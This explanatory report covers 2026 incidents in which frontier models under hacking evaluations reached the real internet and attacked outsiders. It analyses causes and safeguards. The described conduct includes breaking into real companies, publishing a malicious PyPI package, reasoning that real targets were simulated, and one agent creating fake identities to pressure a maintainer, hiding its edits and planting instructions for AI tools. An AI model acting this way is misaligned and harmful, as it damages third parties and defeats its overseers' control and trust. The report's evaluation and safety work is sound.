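On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and began closing the routes the agents had used. It initially blocked all outbound access from its research containers and required every run in them to use a micro virtual machine. It then removed Artifactory from that environment. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model and the models derived from it.

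In August, OpenAI announced a longer-term design that assumes an attacker may take over any single run, service or machine. High-risk or untrusted code must run inside a virtual machine. Two separate sets of network controls surround it, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, so an agent that defeats the first should still face the second. Further controls should prevent a run or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. In July, agents created new links that may have exposed part of OpenAI's research environment to traffic from the internet.

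OpenAI also said that it was isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. It was building tools that use its own models to attack the barriers regularly, because engineers can accidentally open a gap with a change that seems unrelated to security. It expanded its monitoring as well. The work was slow and held up research. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and on 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some research had resumed under the new controls, while other work was waiting for upgrades.

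The new design still leaves a connection open. High-risk runs may not reach the internet directly or through another system, with an exception for certain workflows, which may use a service that supplies cached web content. Other research may use the same service to fetch live pages, with case-by-case approval. In May, agents used the old web cache to create repositories on Hugging Face, so the new service will be safer only if it stops agents from sending anything that can change an outside system.

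## Checking the environment before the run

Models from three developers reached the internet from Irregular's test environments without defeating any controls, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models that they had no internet access. One of Anthropic's models used the open connection in January, but according to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew the connection existed until July.

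Anthropic searched recent tests in its own sandboxes and, as in Irregular's environments, found gaps. Models had used various misconfigurations, although none had led to the compromise of an outside system. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Somebody has to test a sandbox to find out whether it is closed, because a prompt or a design document can't show that.

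### The incidents in Irregular's environments

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026. It disclosed a fourth on 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), after finding that its first search of old transcripts had missed some. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. OpenAI and Meta each disclosed a case in early August.

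| Model | Runs | What outsiders suffered | What nobody had checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | 1 | The model gained administrator access to a machine, collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information | Outbound routes, and whether the command for giving up worked |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The model took credentials and user records from a company, and in one run deleted a user's account | Outbound routes, and whether the fictional company's name was still safe to use |
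| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Fifteen systems ran a malicious package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Outbound routes, and whether a package named in the exercise existed |
| An internal research model at Anthropic | 1 | The model broke into one company's systems, downloaded files and left a remote-control script | Outbound routes, and whether the target would last as long as the run |
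| An OpenAI model, not named | Not given | The model broke into a website and used credentials to operate it | Outbound routes, and the fictional target's name |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, according to press reports | Not given | The model exploited a flaw in another company's service and reportedly changed its internal systems | Outbound routes |

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user in a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the right target without finding the name. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found the site of a real company with a nearly identical name. It recognised that the site was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The site already had users with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left.

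Mythos 5 found a document in its exercise with instructions for employees to install a Python package. The package didn't exist on PyPI, so the model published a malicious one under that name. Anthropic thinks it plausible, but isn't sure, that the exercise's designers intended this solution. Fifteen systems ran the package, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware.

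The environment automatically shut down the internal research model's intended target after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. The model scanned roughly 9,000 other machines in search of the missing one. It misidentified some of the target's neighbours on the network as targets meant for other competitors and broke into one. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

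In January, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model could no longer finish the task, so it tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic's testing software was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also kept exploring, found a route to the internet and broke into an outsider's machine. The run ended only when the model had used up its allowance of text.

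Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July, and OpenAI published it on 4 August. A model had attacked a real website because the site's domain matched the name of the fictional target. Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's own data, though its audit was still under way. The other affected developer, Meta, has published less. Shepparton News reported that Meta confirmed a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service.

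The model's name and the account of changes to the other company's systems come from unnamed sources quoted by Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. CyberInsider noted that Meta had not confirmed which model it was. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Meta promised a "full retrospective". On 7 August, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta in a letter what exactly the misconfiguration was and whether anyone had known that the task was solvable as designed.

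### One fault or several

Irregular maintains that the disclosures after 30 July all concern the same underlying issue as the first, and are not materially separate incidents. It traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario. OpenAI's case is consistent with this claim, since it involved a name collision like the one in the Opus 4.7 incident. Irregular has also described Meta's case as the same issue.

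But a single scenario can't explain everything Anthropic found. Anthropic reported that its first three incidents each happened in a different fictional scenario. The fourth happened in another challenge in the same environment. Only the Opus 4.7 incident involved the company's name.

The accounts are compatible if there were two faults. The scenario with the unlucky name would explain why models from several developers attacked the same domain, and open connections across the wider environment would explain how all the models got out. Irregular attributes most of the issues it found to internet access controls.

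Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, which would have been enough if the fault lay in one scenario. If the fault lay in the environment, every other scenario in that environment also needed checking. Irregular says it has fixed the access problems and added further safeguards.

### A fictional company with a real domain

Designers of hacking exercises invent companies, staff and websites to make the practice target realistic. Irregular normally checks that an invented company name doesn't match an existing company or website, but in this case its first review missed the real domain, which was not widely known. Irregular used the scenario to test models for several customers, so the missed match exposed the same outsider to all of those tests.

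Sites with similar names are also a danger. In one run, a model went to a different site whose name was only somewhat similar and obtained credentials that someone had posted publicly. A search for the exact name would not have found that site.

A domain name that is free when the designer chooses it may be registered later. Suppose a firm's scenarios use 50 invented names, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of being taken in any month. After a year, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one has been taken (1 − 0.998⁶⁰⁰). Even with monthly checks, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that someone had taken a name since the last check. Irregular now calls for a systematic review before each run, which would leave almost no time for a new match to appear.

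In the Mythos 5 incident, by contrast, the package named in the exercise did not exist on the public registry, so the model could create it there. A check for existing owners alone would have passed the name as safe. Evaluators should therefore check both whether somebody already owns a name and whether an agent could claim it.

Checking names is less important than closing the network. Without a connection, a model can't reach a company that happens to share its target's name. Anthropic's four incidents all happened with the network open, and three of them involved no confusion over a company's name. But checking names takes little effort and protects outsiders if the network turns out to be open.

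### Confirming that outbound routes are closed

In August, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers of its unreleased models to follow a set of practices, several of which apply before a run begins.

Before every evaluation, testers should verify that the sandbox is sealed except for the permitted connection to the model's API. A single check when the environment is new would not catch later changes. They should also keep the API keys outside the sandbox.

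Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and the same should be true of the cases at OpenAI and Meta. But the check has to cover every machine the agent can reach. Opus 4.7's container had a direct connection to the internet, which a simple test from that container would have revealed. Mythos 5 got out with credentials it found during its exercise. The research model, like the early Opus 4.6 before it, got out through the machines it was supposed to attack, which were online. In these last three cases, a tester who checked only the agent's starting machine could have found it isolated and approved the run.

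This is probably why Anthropic's July account refers to validating "all internet access paths". Even a thorough check covers only the routes the evaluators know about.

### Having the model probe the sandbox

Anthropic asks partners to have the model under test look for unknown ways out of the sandbox. The model first analyses the sandbox's configuration without running anything, then tries to escape. It is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise it closely, and the sandbox should have no internet access during the exercise. Ideally, a second sandbox surrounds the first, so the model is still contained if it escapes.

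The probe should come after the check on outbound routes. If the sandbox has been left online by mistake, a model trying to break out of it could cause the incident that the exercise is meant to prevent.

Even a short probe would probably have found the gaps in Irregular's environments, because Mythos 5 reached the internet at its 30th action in a run of nearly 1,900. Rarer weaknesses need much more testing. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw in any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, 100 supervised attempts have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. An evaluation of 5,000 runs has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one escape. Anthropic therefore recommends that partners test their environments at length before they begin an evaluation.

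A probe might also have found the flaws in OpenAI's package service, but that is less certain because OpenAI's own sandbox tests had missed them.

The supervisors also need to check the model's report against network records, because the model may misjudge what it has reached. Anthropic's internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. When Anthropic replayed that part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75 per cent of the time. A model like this could get out of a sandbox it was probing and report that it was still inside.

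### Confirming that the task can be solved

Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. It warns that when a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for other ways to finish and become more likely to act outside the intended scope. OpenAI's impossible spreadsheet task had this effect in May.

Broken tasks are common enough to justify checking for them before a run. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month and reviewed them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems including broken tasks, misconfigurations and opportunities to cheat.

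Anthropic has since tested its models on simulated capture-the-flag tasks whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. In 82 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or planting a malicious package. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. An automated tester was also trying to provoke this behaviour, so the rates don't show how much of it was due to the tasks themselves. Still, they suggest that a task with no solution within its scope remains risky even with a better-behaved model.

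In the two incidents where a target disappeared, the target was working when the run began, so a quick check at the start would not have been enough. For the research model, somebody would have had to compare the target's 24-hour limit with how long the model might work. The early Opus 4.6 broke its target machine itself, which only a check during the run could have detected. However, testing the abort command beforehand would have shown that the model had no way to stop.

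Letting an agent end an impossible task can make a large difference. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task, without penalty, if a failure in the environment had made the task impossible. Starting from the point where it discovered that its target was down, the model gave up within four turns in every replay. The replays used simulated results, so the rate in a live run could be lower. Still, checking that an agent can give up is much easier than foreseeing every way in which a task might become impossible.

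It also helps to work through the intended solution with the network disconnected. If the intended solution to the Mythos 5 exercise was for the model to publish a package, the sandbox needed its own imitation of PyPI. Trying the solution offline would have shown whether it had one.

None of this guarantees that a particular model will succeed. Anthropic doesn't describe Opus 4.7's task as impossible, but the model failed at it for most of its run before turning to the real company. A solvable task can create the same pressure if it is too hard for the model, and evaluators can't remove that pressure without giving up difficult tests.

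### Agreeing the setup in writing

Anthropic blamed its July incidents on both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with Irregular. The two companies may never have agreed whether the internet connection should be on, which is a different fault from both wanting it off and somebody leaving it on. Such a misunderstanding is easy to imagine because Irregular considers controlled internet access critical to some of its evaluations. Anthropic wrote in its prompt that there was no access, Irregular supplied the environment, and nobody checked one against the other.

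Irregular now plans a clearer process for recording each challenge's setup, assumptions and parameters with its customers. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, considers requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation and credential handling.

A written record of the access Irregular actually supplied could have exposed the conflict between the prompt and the environment before any model ran. But if both companies had written "no internet access", the record would have repeated their mistake. The record is therefore most useful to whoever tests the outbound routes, because they can see from it what result to expect.

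The incidents suggest including some less obvious details, such as how long each target stays up, how the model can abandon a task and when somebody last checked the invented names. If one company sets a 24-hour limit on the target and the other decides how long the model may work, neither will notice a conflict unless both numbers are in the same document.

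## Telling the agent what is in scope

An agent learns about a test from its prompt and from what it finds once it starts work. It never sees the agreement between the developer and the outside tester. In all four of its incidents, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The prompts gave a fictional scenario, a target and a flag, but didn't list the systems the model could touch or limit where it could search.

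### Claims and instructions

In its August guidance, Anthropic asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). It also asks them to state in every prompt which targets, actions and parts of the network are in and out of scope.

If the network is closed, the claim and the instruction lead to the same result. If somebody has left it open, the claim is false and gives the agent no guidance on what to do if it finds a connection. It also gives the agent a reason to mistake a real company's site for a prop that the designers built, since the agent supposedly can't be on the internet. Good exercises do contain realistic props, as Anthropic pointed out in July, so a convincing website proves little on its own. The instruction applies either way, so the agent can follow it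 without working out whether the network is open.

However, a false claim in the prompt should only delay the agent's discovery that it is online. Suppose an agent starts out 99.9 per cent sure that it is offline, then finds independent pieces of evidence that are each 20 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. It should put the chance that it is online at about 2 per cent after one piece, 29 per cent after two and 89 per cent after three. If an agent finds dozens of such signs and still calls everything simulated, the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

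Instructions can also fail to keep an agent in scope. Irregular's instructions identified the right target, but some models still attacked a real domain. Naming a target doesn't tell an agent that everything else is off limits. In PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the security executive Kok Tin Gan argues that people who give an AI a goal and let it choose the method should expect it to act outside the scope they had in mind.

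AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access in its July test, so they needed a more specific instruction than a ban on using it. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet. A suitable rule might have allowed downloads but forbidden the agents to open accounts, post anything or contact anyone.

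In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained the scope. Its later experiments suggest that instructions are less reliable than it thought.

### How Anthropic examined the runs

On 9 September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment, a study of whether the models had behaved as their developer intended. It used four methods to examine three of the four incidents in depth.

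The researchers read the models' actions and written reasoning. They also cut off transcripts at chosen points, inserted a question from a human and collected the models' answers. Both methods depend on the model reporting its reasons accurately. Models don't write down everything that influences them, and small changes in a question's wording changed the answers.

In other experiments, the researchers altered the evidence in a transcript and re-ran the model from that point to see whether it still took the harmful action. Where a re-run lasted several turns, another Claude model made up the tool results. These experiments don't rely on what the model says about itself, but the edits can't reproduce the original environment perfectly, and the model may be continuing harmful behaviour already in the transcript.

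The researchers also inspected the models' internal activity with two tools. One turns the activity into a descriptive paragraph, which may be partly invented. The other measures how closely the activity resembles what usually precedes a given word, so it produces only single words.

Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. It used language models to grade most of the outputs and could not check them all by hand, so it is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate.

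The assessment found two failings. *Biased reasoning* means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that help justify what the model is doing. *Recklessness* is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. A model can be reckless even when it understands where it is. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, attacked a company it knew to be real.

### Claude Mythos 5

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI while maintaining that the site was simulated. Early in the run, it had written that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay". According to Anthropic, it dismissed this worry because it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the sites' genuine security certificates, and because it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged.

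Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing separate copies of the model each tool result from the run on its own. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only three results, about 1 per cent, as signs of the real internet. It described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the rest. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies didn't see the earlier context, including the false claim about the network. A model that trusted that claim had some reason to read the same results differently.

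The false claim can't easily explain how the model's answers changed during the run. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on the PyPI plan, the model said they might in as many as 88 per cent of its answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15 per cent, and it was near zero when the model published the package, roughly 1,400 actions into the run. The prompt had not changed and the evidence of a real internet had grown, so the figure should have risen.

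When the researchers described a question as a private note that the operators wouldn't see, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent. When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7 per cent.

Next, Anthropic re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the plan, with added signs that the systems were real. The model now raised the possibility of a real target in about 88 per cent of re-runs, up from 11 per cent. But it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45 per cent, roughly the same rate as without the added signs. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated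 way to upload the package in 22 per cent of re-runs.

In the experiment most useful to evaluators, Anthropic inserted a reminder close to the points where the model took harmful actions, stating that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55 per cent if it had taken one turn since, and 40 per cent if it had taken three. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents.

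In a long run, a scope statement at the top of the prompt may be more than a thousand actions old by the time it matters, so evaluators should repeat it during the run. The experiment may understate the value of an early instruction, because the model had already come close to an attack when it read the reminder. With a clear rule from the start, it might never have considered one. But even the most recent reminder failed one time in ten, so a scope statement can't replace a closed network.

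The model's internal activity gave weaker evidence. Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of those, descriptions of its internal activity suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive, but it is consistent with doubts that the model didn't write down.

### The internal research model

After its target shut down, the internal research model used roughly 50,000 tokens, or units of text, reasoning about whether the internet it had found was real. Some of the evidence was confusing, because the security certificates were genuine but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. Separate copies of the model judged that 66 per cent of the evidence pointed to the real internet, whereas the model itself had interpreted only 31 per cent that way. When Anthropic asked the model whether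 its reasoning had been biased, it at least partly agreed every time, and in 28 per cent of its answers it also switched to concluding that the environment was real.

In the original run, this model stopped when it recognised a real company. Anthropic treated that as an encouraging sign in July, but the re-runs suggest it was luck. Starting from the same moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions had the same independent chance of ending the attack, the model would have continued for about 180 actions on average. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

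The model responded to evidence, but not always by giving up. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, but always backed off when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real. In another experiment, they replayed the model's earlier deliberation with only clear evidence that the internet was real. The model left the real systems alone, but always looked for another target that might be simulated.

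The agent's answers did not reliably predict its actions. Anthropic asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, and it said no in 225 of 300 cases. In 210 of those cases it continued with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company without needing to believe that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic asked whether the target was a real operating company, the model answered yes 89 per cent of the time. But 75 per cent of the time it said it had permission to access the system. It considered an arrangement between the company and the organisers of the exercise the most likely explanation.

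Only 1.5 per cent of re-runs contained reasoning that questioned who owned the site or whether the model had permission. But when the researchers asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not.

Adding evidence that the company was real made little difference. The model acted against the site in about 69 per cent of unmodified re-runs, and in 67 per cent after the researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining actions only read data. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

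A clear scope statement would therefore probably have helped more here than in the Mythos 5 incident. Correcting the false claim about the network might not have helped at all, because the model had already identified the company as real. Anthropic's preliminary look at the early version of Opus 4.6 is consistent with this. That model never described its environment as simulated, but it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise in 87 per cent of its reasoning passages.

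### When the summary forbids the attack

In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 also described real people as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's attempt to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. During long runs, the testing software periodically replaces the earlier transcript with a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The summaries from this run used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so the agent's own notes about its environment were now false.

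The researchers replaced this wording with neutral terms. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools. When asked after about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples. They note that testers would normally put such an order in the prompt, where it might have more effect.

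Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 invalid reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep one. Another was the circular argument that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger. A model that reasons this way can treat a rule meant to protect outsiders as evidence that no outsiders are present.

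All the invalid reasons favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", and it closely resembles what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Five other models, including two from OpenAI, also often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. This result depended partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and behaviour in just three models, all from Anthropic.

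### Repeating the behaviour in simulation

Seven runs are too few to show how often a model behaves like this. Anthropic therefore built the simulated tasks described earlier, which had no solution within their scope, and reported results from 150 runs. AISI built 100 scenarios, each starting with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking task, and ran most models through them two to five times. Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity, while the AISI figures below cover only attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

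| Model | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Mythos 5 has by far the highest rate in both tests. The rates for the newer models depend heavily on the set-up and on what the testers count. Anthropic's test does not show steady progress from one model to the next, because the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 21 and 22 per cent of runs, less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1.

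Anthropic saw a clearer improvement on coding tasks outside cybersecurity that the model could complete only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

In Anthropic's hacking scenario, the models took severely harmful actions only after concluding that the environment or the people in it were fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people it met as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm only after stating that the environment was simulated.

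A simulation can't settle how a model would treat a real target. Suppose a model acts harmfully only when it thinks its target is fake. The risk to a real target is then m × h, where m is the chance that the model mistakes the target for a fake and h is the chance that it then acts harmfully. If h is 40 per cent, the risk is 0.4 per cent when m is 1 per cent, but 24 per cent when m is 60 per cent. A simulation can help to estimate h, but it can't measure m directly, because a model that calls a simulated target fake is correct. The direct way to measure m is to give the model access to real systems, which could cause the harm that the evaluators want to prevent.

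Simulations can also make a model look safer than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while Anthropic's later models did so much more often. The later models' lower rates of harm could mean they are better behaved or better at recognising the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is hard to judge for a different reason. It attempted to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of runs, but stated in 89 per cent that its tool results were fabricated.

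The researchers still advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model says none of it is real. Models sometimes say this during real work too. OpenAI reported such statements in 0.76 per cent of its internal deployment traffic.

### Environment or model

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models they had no internet access, and they had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulations. By the end of August, Anthropic thought both the set-up and the models' behaviour had contributed. In September, it called the behaviour misaligned and said it had been wrong to make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said about them.

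Irregular doesn't think the incident in which a fictional company shared its name with a real domain reveals anything notable about any particular model. The site lacked common protections, so most leading models could have broken into it. Models from more than one developer did attack the domain, which supports Irregular's view. But the site's weakness explains why the models succeeded, not why they attacked it. Irregular's argument also doesn't cover the PyPI incident, where the model had to work much harder to reach outsiders.

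AISI's July test is better evidence that the model matters, because several models faced the same challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent). AISI counted 10 such runs out of 122 across all the models, which leaves one in the other models' 79 runs (about 1 per cent). The runs weren't independent, but the gap is too large for the environment alone to explain it convincingly.

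Anthropic also placed different models at the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 always did. But Opus 5 almost never held back when it was placed at the point where the internal research model began to attack neighbouring machines.

A comparison of two training runs offers further evidence. Anthropic had prepared exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked, but it left them out of the final version of Mythos 5 because it doubted their quality and its employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. It trained another version from the same intermediate model with a wider range of such exercises, and scored both versions for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The new version averaged about 2.8 and the released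 one 4.1. Both faced the same test scenarios, so the environment can't explain the difference.

The open connection made it possible for the models to harm outsiders, and differences between the models help explain why some did this much more often than others. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) likewise treats alignment as a contributing cause, but adds that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

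METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, which the two organisations can extend. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on either organisation's incidents.

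## Tests run on the open internet

When an evaluator knowingly connects an agent to the internet, the agent can affect outsiders without bypassing any controls. Their protection depends mostly on the agent's instructions and its own choices. In July 2026, during AISI's hacking test, an agent with this kind of access tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A week earlier, a model that Anthropic was testing on ordinary web pages sent a false murder tip to a police website in Philadelphia.

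### The AISI test

To compare a new cyber range with one it already used, AISI ran seven models on both. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It worked in a virtual machine with internet access for downloads, and the developers' cyber classifiers were turned off.

AISI later reviewed more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run, according to *AI Security Incident Case*, an account by the security company NSFOCUS. AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions, all between 25 and 28 July.

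| Model | Runs | Runs with an out-of-scope action | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 took 89 per cent of the out-of-scope actions. AISI tested it more than any other model, but it accounted for only 35 per cent of the runs, so the extra testing explains little of the difference between models.

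The zeros for the other five models are weaker evidence than they look, because these models averaged only about nine runs each. A model that acts out of scope in about one run in five, as Mythos 5 did, would still complete nine independent runs without doing so about 12 per cent of the time. For a model that acts out of scope in one run in twenty, the figure is 63 per cent. The test therefore can't show that any of the five is safe to connect to the internet.

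The number of runs is also more informative than the number of actions, since one agent pursuing one plan can take several actions. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. But each of the nine Mythos 5 runs contained at least one action, so no single run can account for more than nine of the 17 Mythos 5 actions. The discrepancy may be partly because agents in some runs took up what agents in others had left behind.

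One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, which later agents found and followed. According to NSFOCUS, agents exchanged credentials in a shared GitHub repository, and one wrote rules asking the rest to share any solutions they found and to be careful with their shared limit on requests.

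The virtual machines kept these agents away from AISI's systems but not from each other, since they could all reach the same public website. OpenAI's agents had similarly used a package service as a message board. This was a problem for AISI's measurements as well as for safety, because AISI had set out to compare two ranges, and an agent that starts with another's notes is not making an independent attempt.

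### The attempt on a public project

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means putting harmful code into software that other people will use. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

The agent first researched the project's maintainers. It then submitted a change containing malicious code, which a maintainer had to approve before it could be added to the software. To get approval, the agent created several fake identities and used them to pressure a real maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

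The agent also sent people messages and files meant to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. It left hidden instructions where it expected automated AI systems to read and obey them. AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI regards the deception as a by-product of the agent's effort to complete the task.

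AISI's technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), describes the activity as "directed at what were, in practice, real people and organisations". This does not show whether the agents believed their targets were real. When AISI later replayed the incident in simulation, Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although the evidence did not support this. Its judgement of who was real may therefore have been worst late in the run, when it mattered most.

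Järviniemi and colleagues break this kind of attack into five stages, in which an agent investigates an outsider, prepares an attack, creates a fake identity, influences a human reviewer and tries to deliver the malicious code. In 100 simulated scenarios, all eight models often investigated an outsider, but they differed in whether they went on to develop and deliver an attack.

Investigating a target and preparing an attack require little more than reading, downloading and working inside the sandbox, so these stages don't affect anyone outside the test. Creating a fake identity affects outsiders because the agent has to register with a real service. AISI had opened the connection for downloads, so it needed to allow only the kind of access used in the first two stages. If it had let the agents read and download but not register, post or send, Mythos 5 could still have planned its attack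 but would have found it much harder to reach the maintainer.

### Why AISI thinks it happened

AISI says the basic cause was the agent's persistence. The challenge was hard, and when the more obvious approaches failed, the agent kept looking for others. Some of the approaches it found involved deceiving people.

Errors in the task made this worse. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt misled the agent into believing that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. Like Anthropic, AISI thinks that seemingly impossible tasks encourage such behaviour. But correcting the prompts would not have removed the problem, because in some runs agents acted out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

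AISI also had not told the agents not to use the open internet against people or manipulate them. It had not been clear to the institute that models with safety training needed this instruction. The later replays suggest that it should not have relied on the models to consider such harm unprompted. When a model continued the attack, its reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of transcripts, depending on the model.

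The remaining cause was AISI's outdated judgement that open internet access was an acceptable risk. Agents could do more with the same connection than before, such as keeping up several false identities over a day and a half.

Järviniemi and colleagues found evidence that an earlier model's good record can be misleading. When Mythos 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack in the simulated scenarios, they mostly gave practical reasons, such as being unable to open an account they needed. The other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. If only practical obstacles stop a model, a more skilled successor with the same inclinations will attack more often.

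The rates of attempted delivery fit this explanation. They rose steeply from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and among OpenAI's models they rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, though Astra usually stated that its tool results were fabricated. An evaluator who has seen hundreds of uneventful runs with open access has therefore learned something about the models tested, but much less about the next model.

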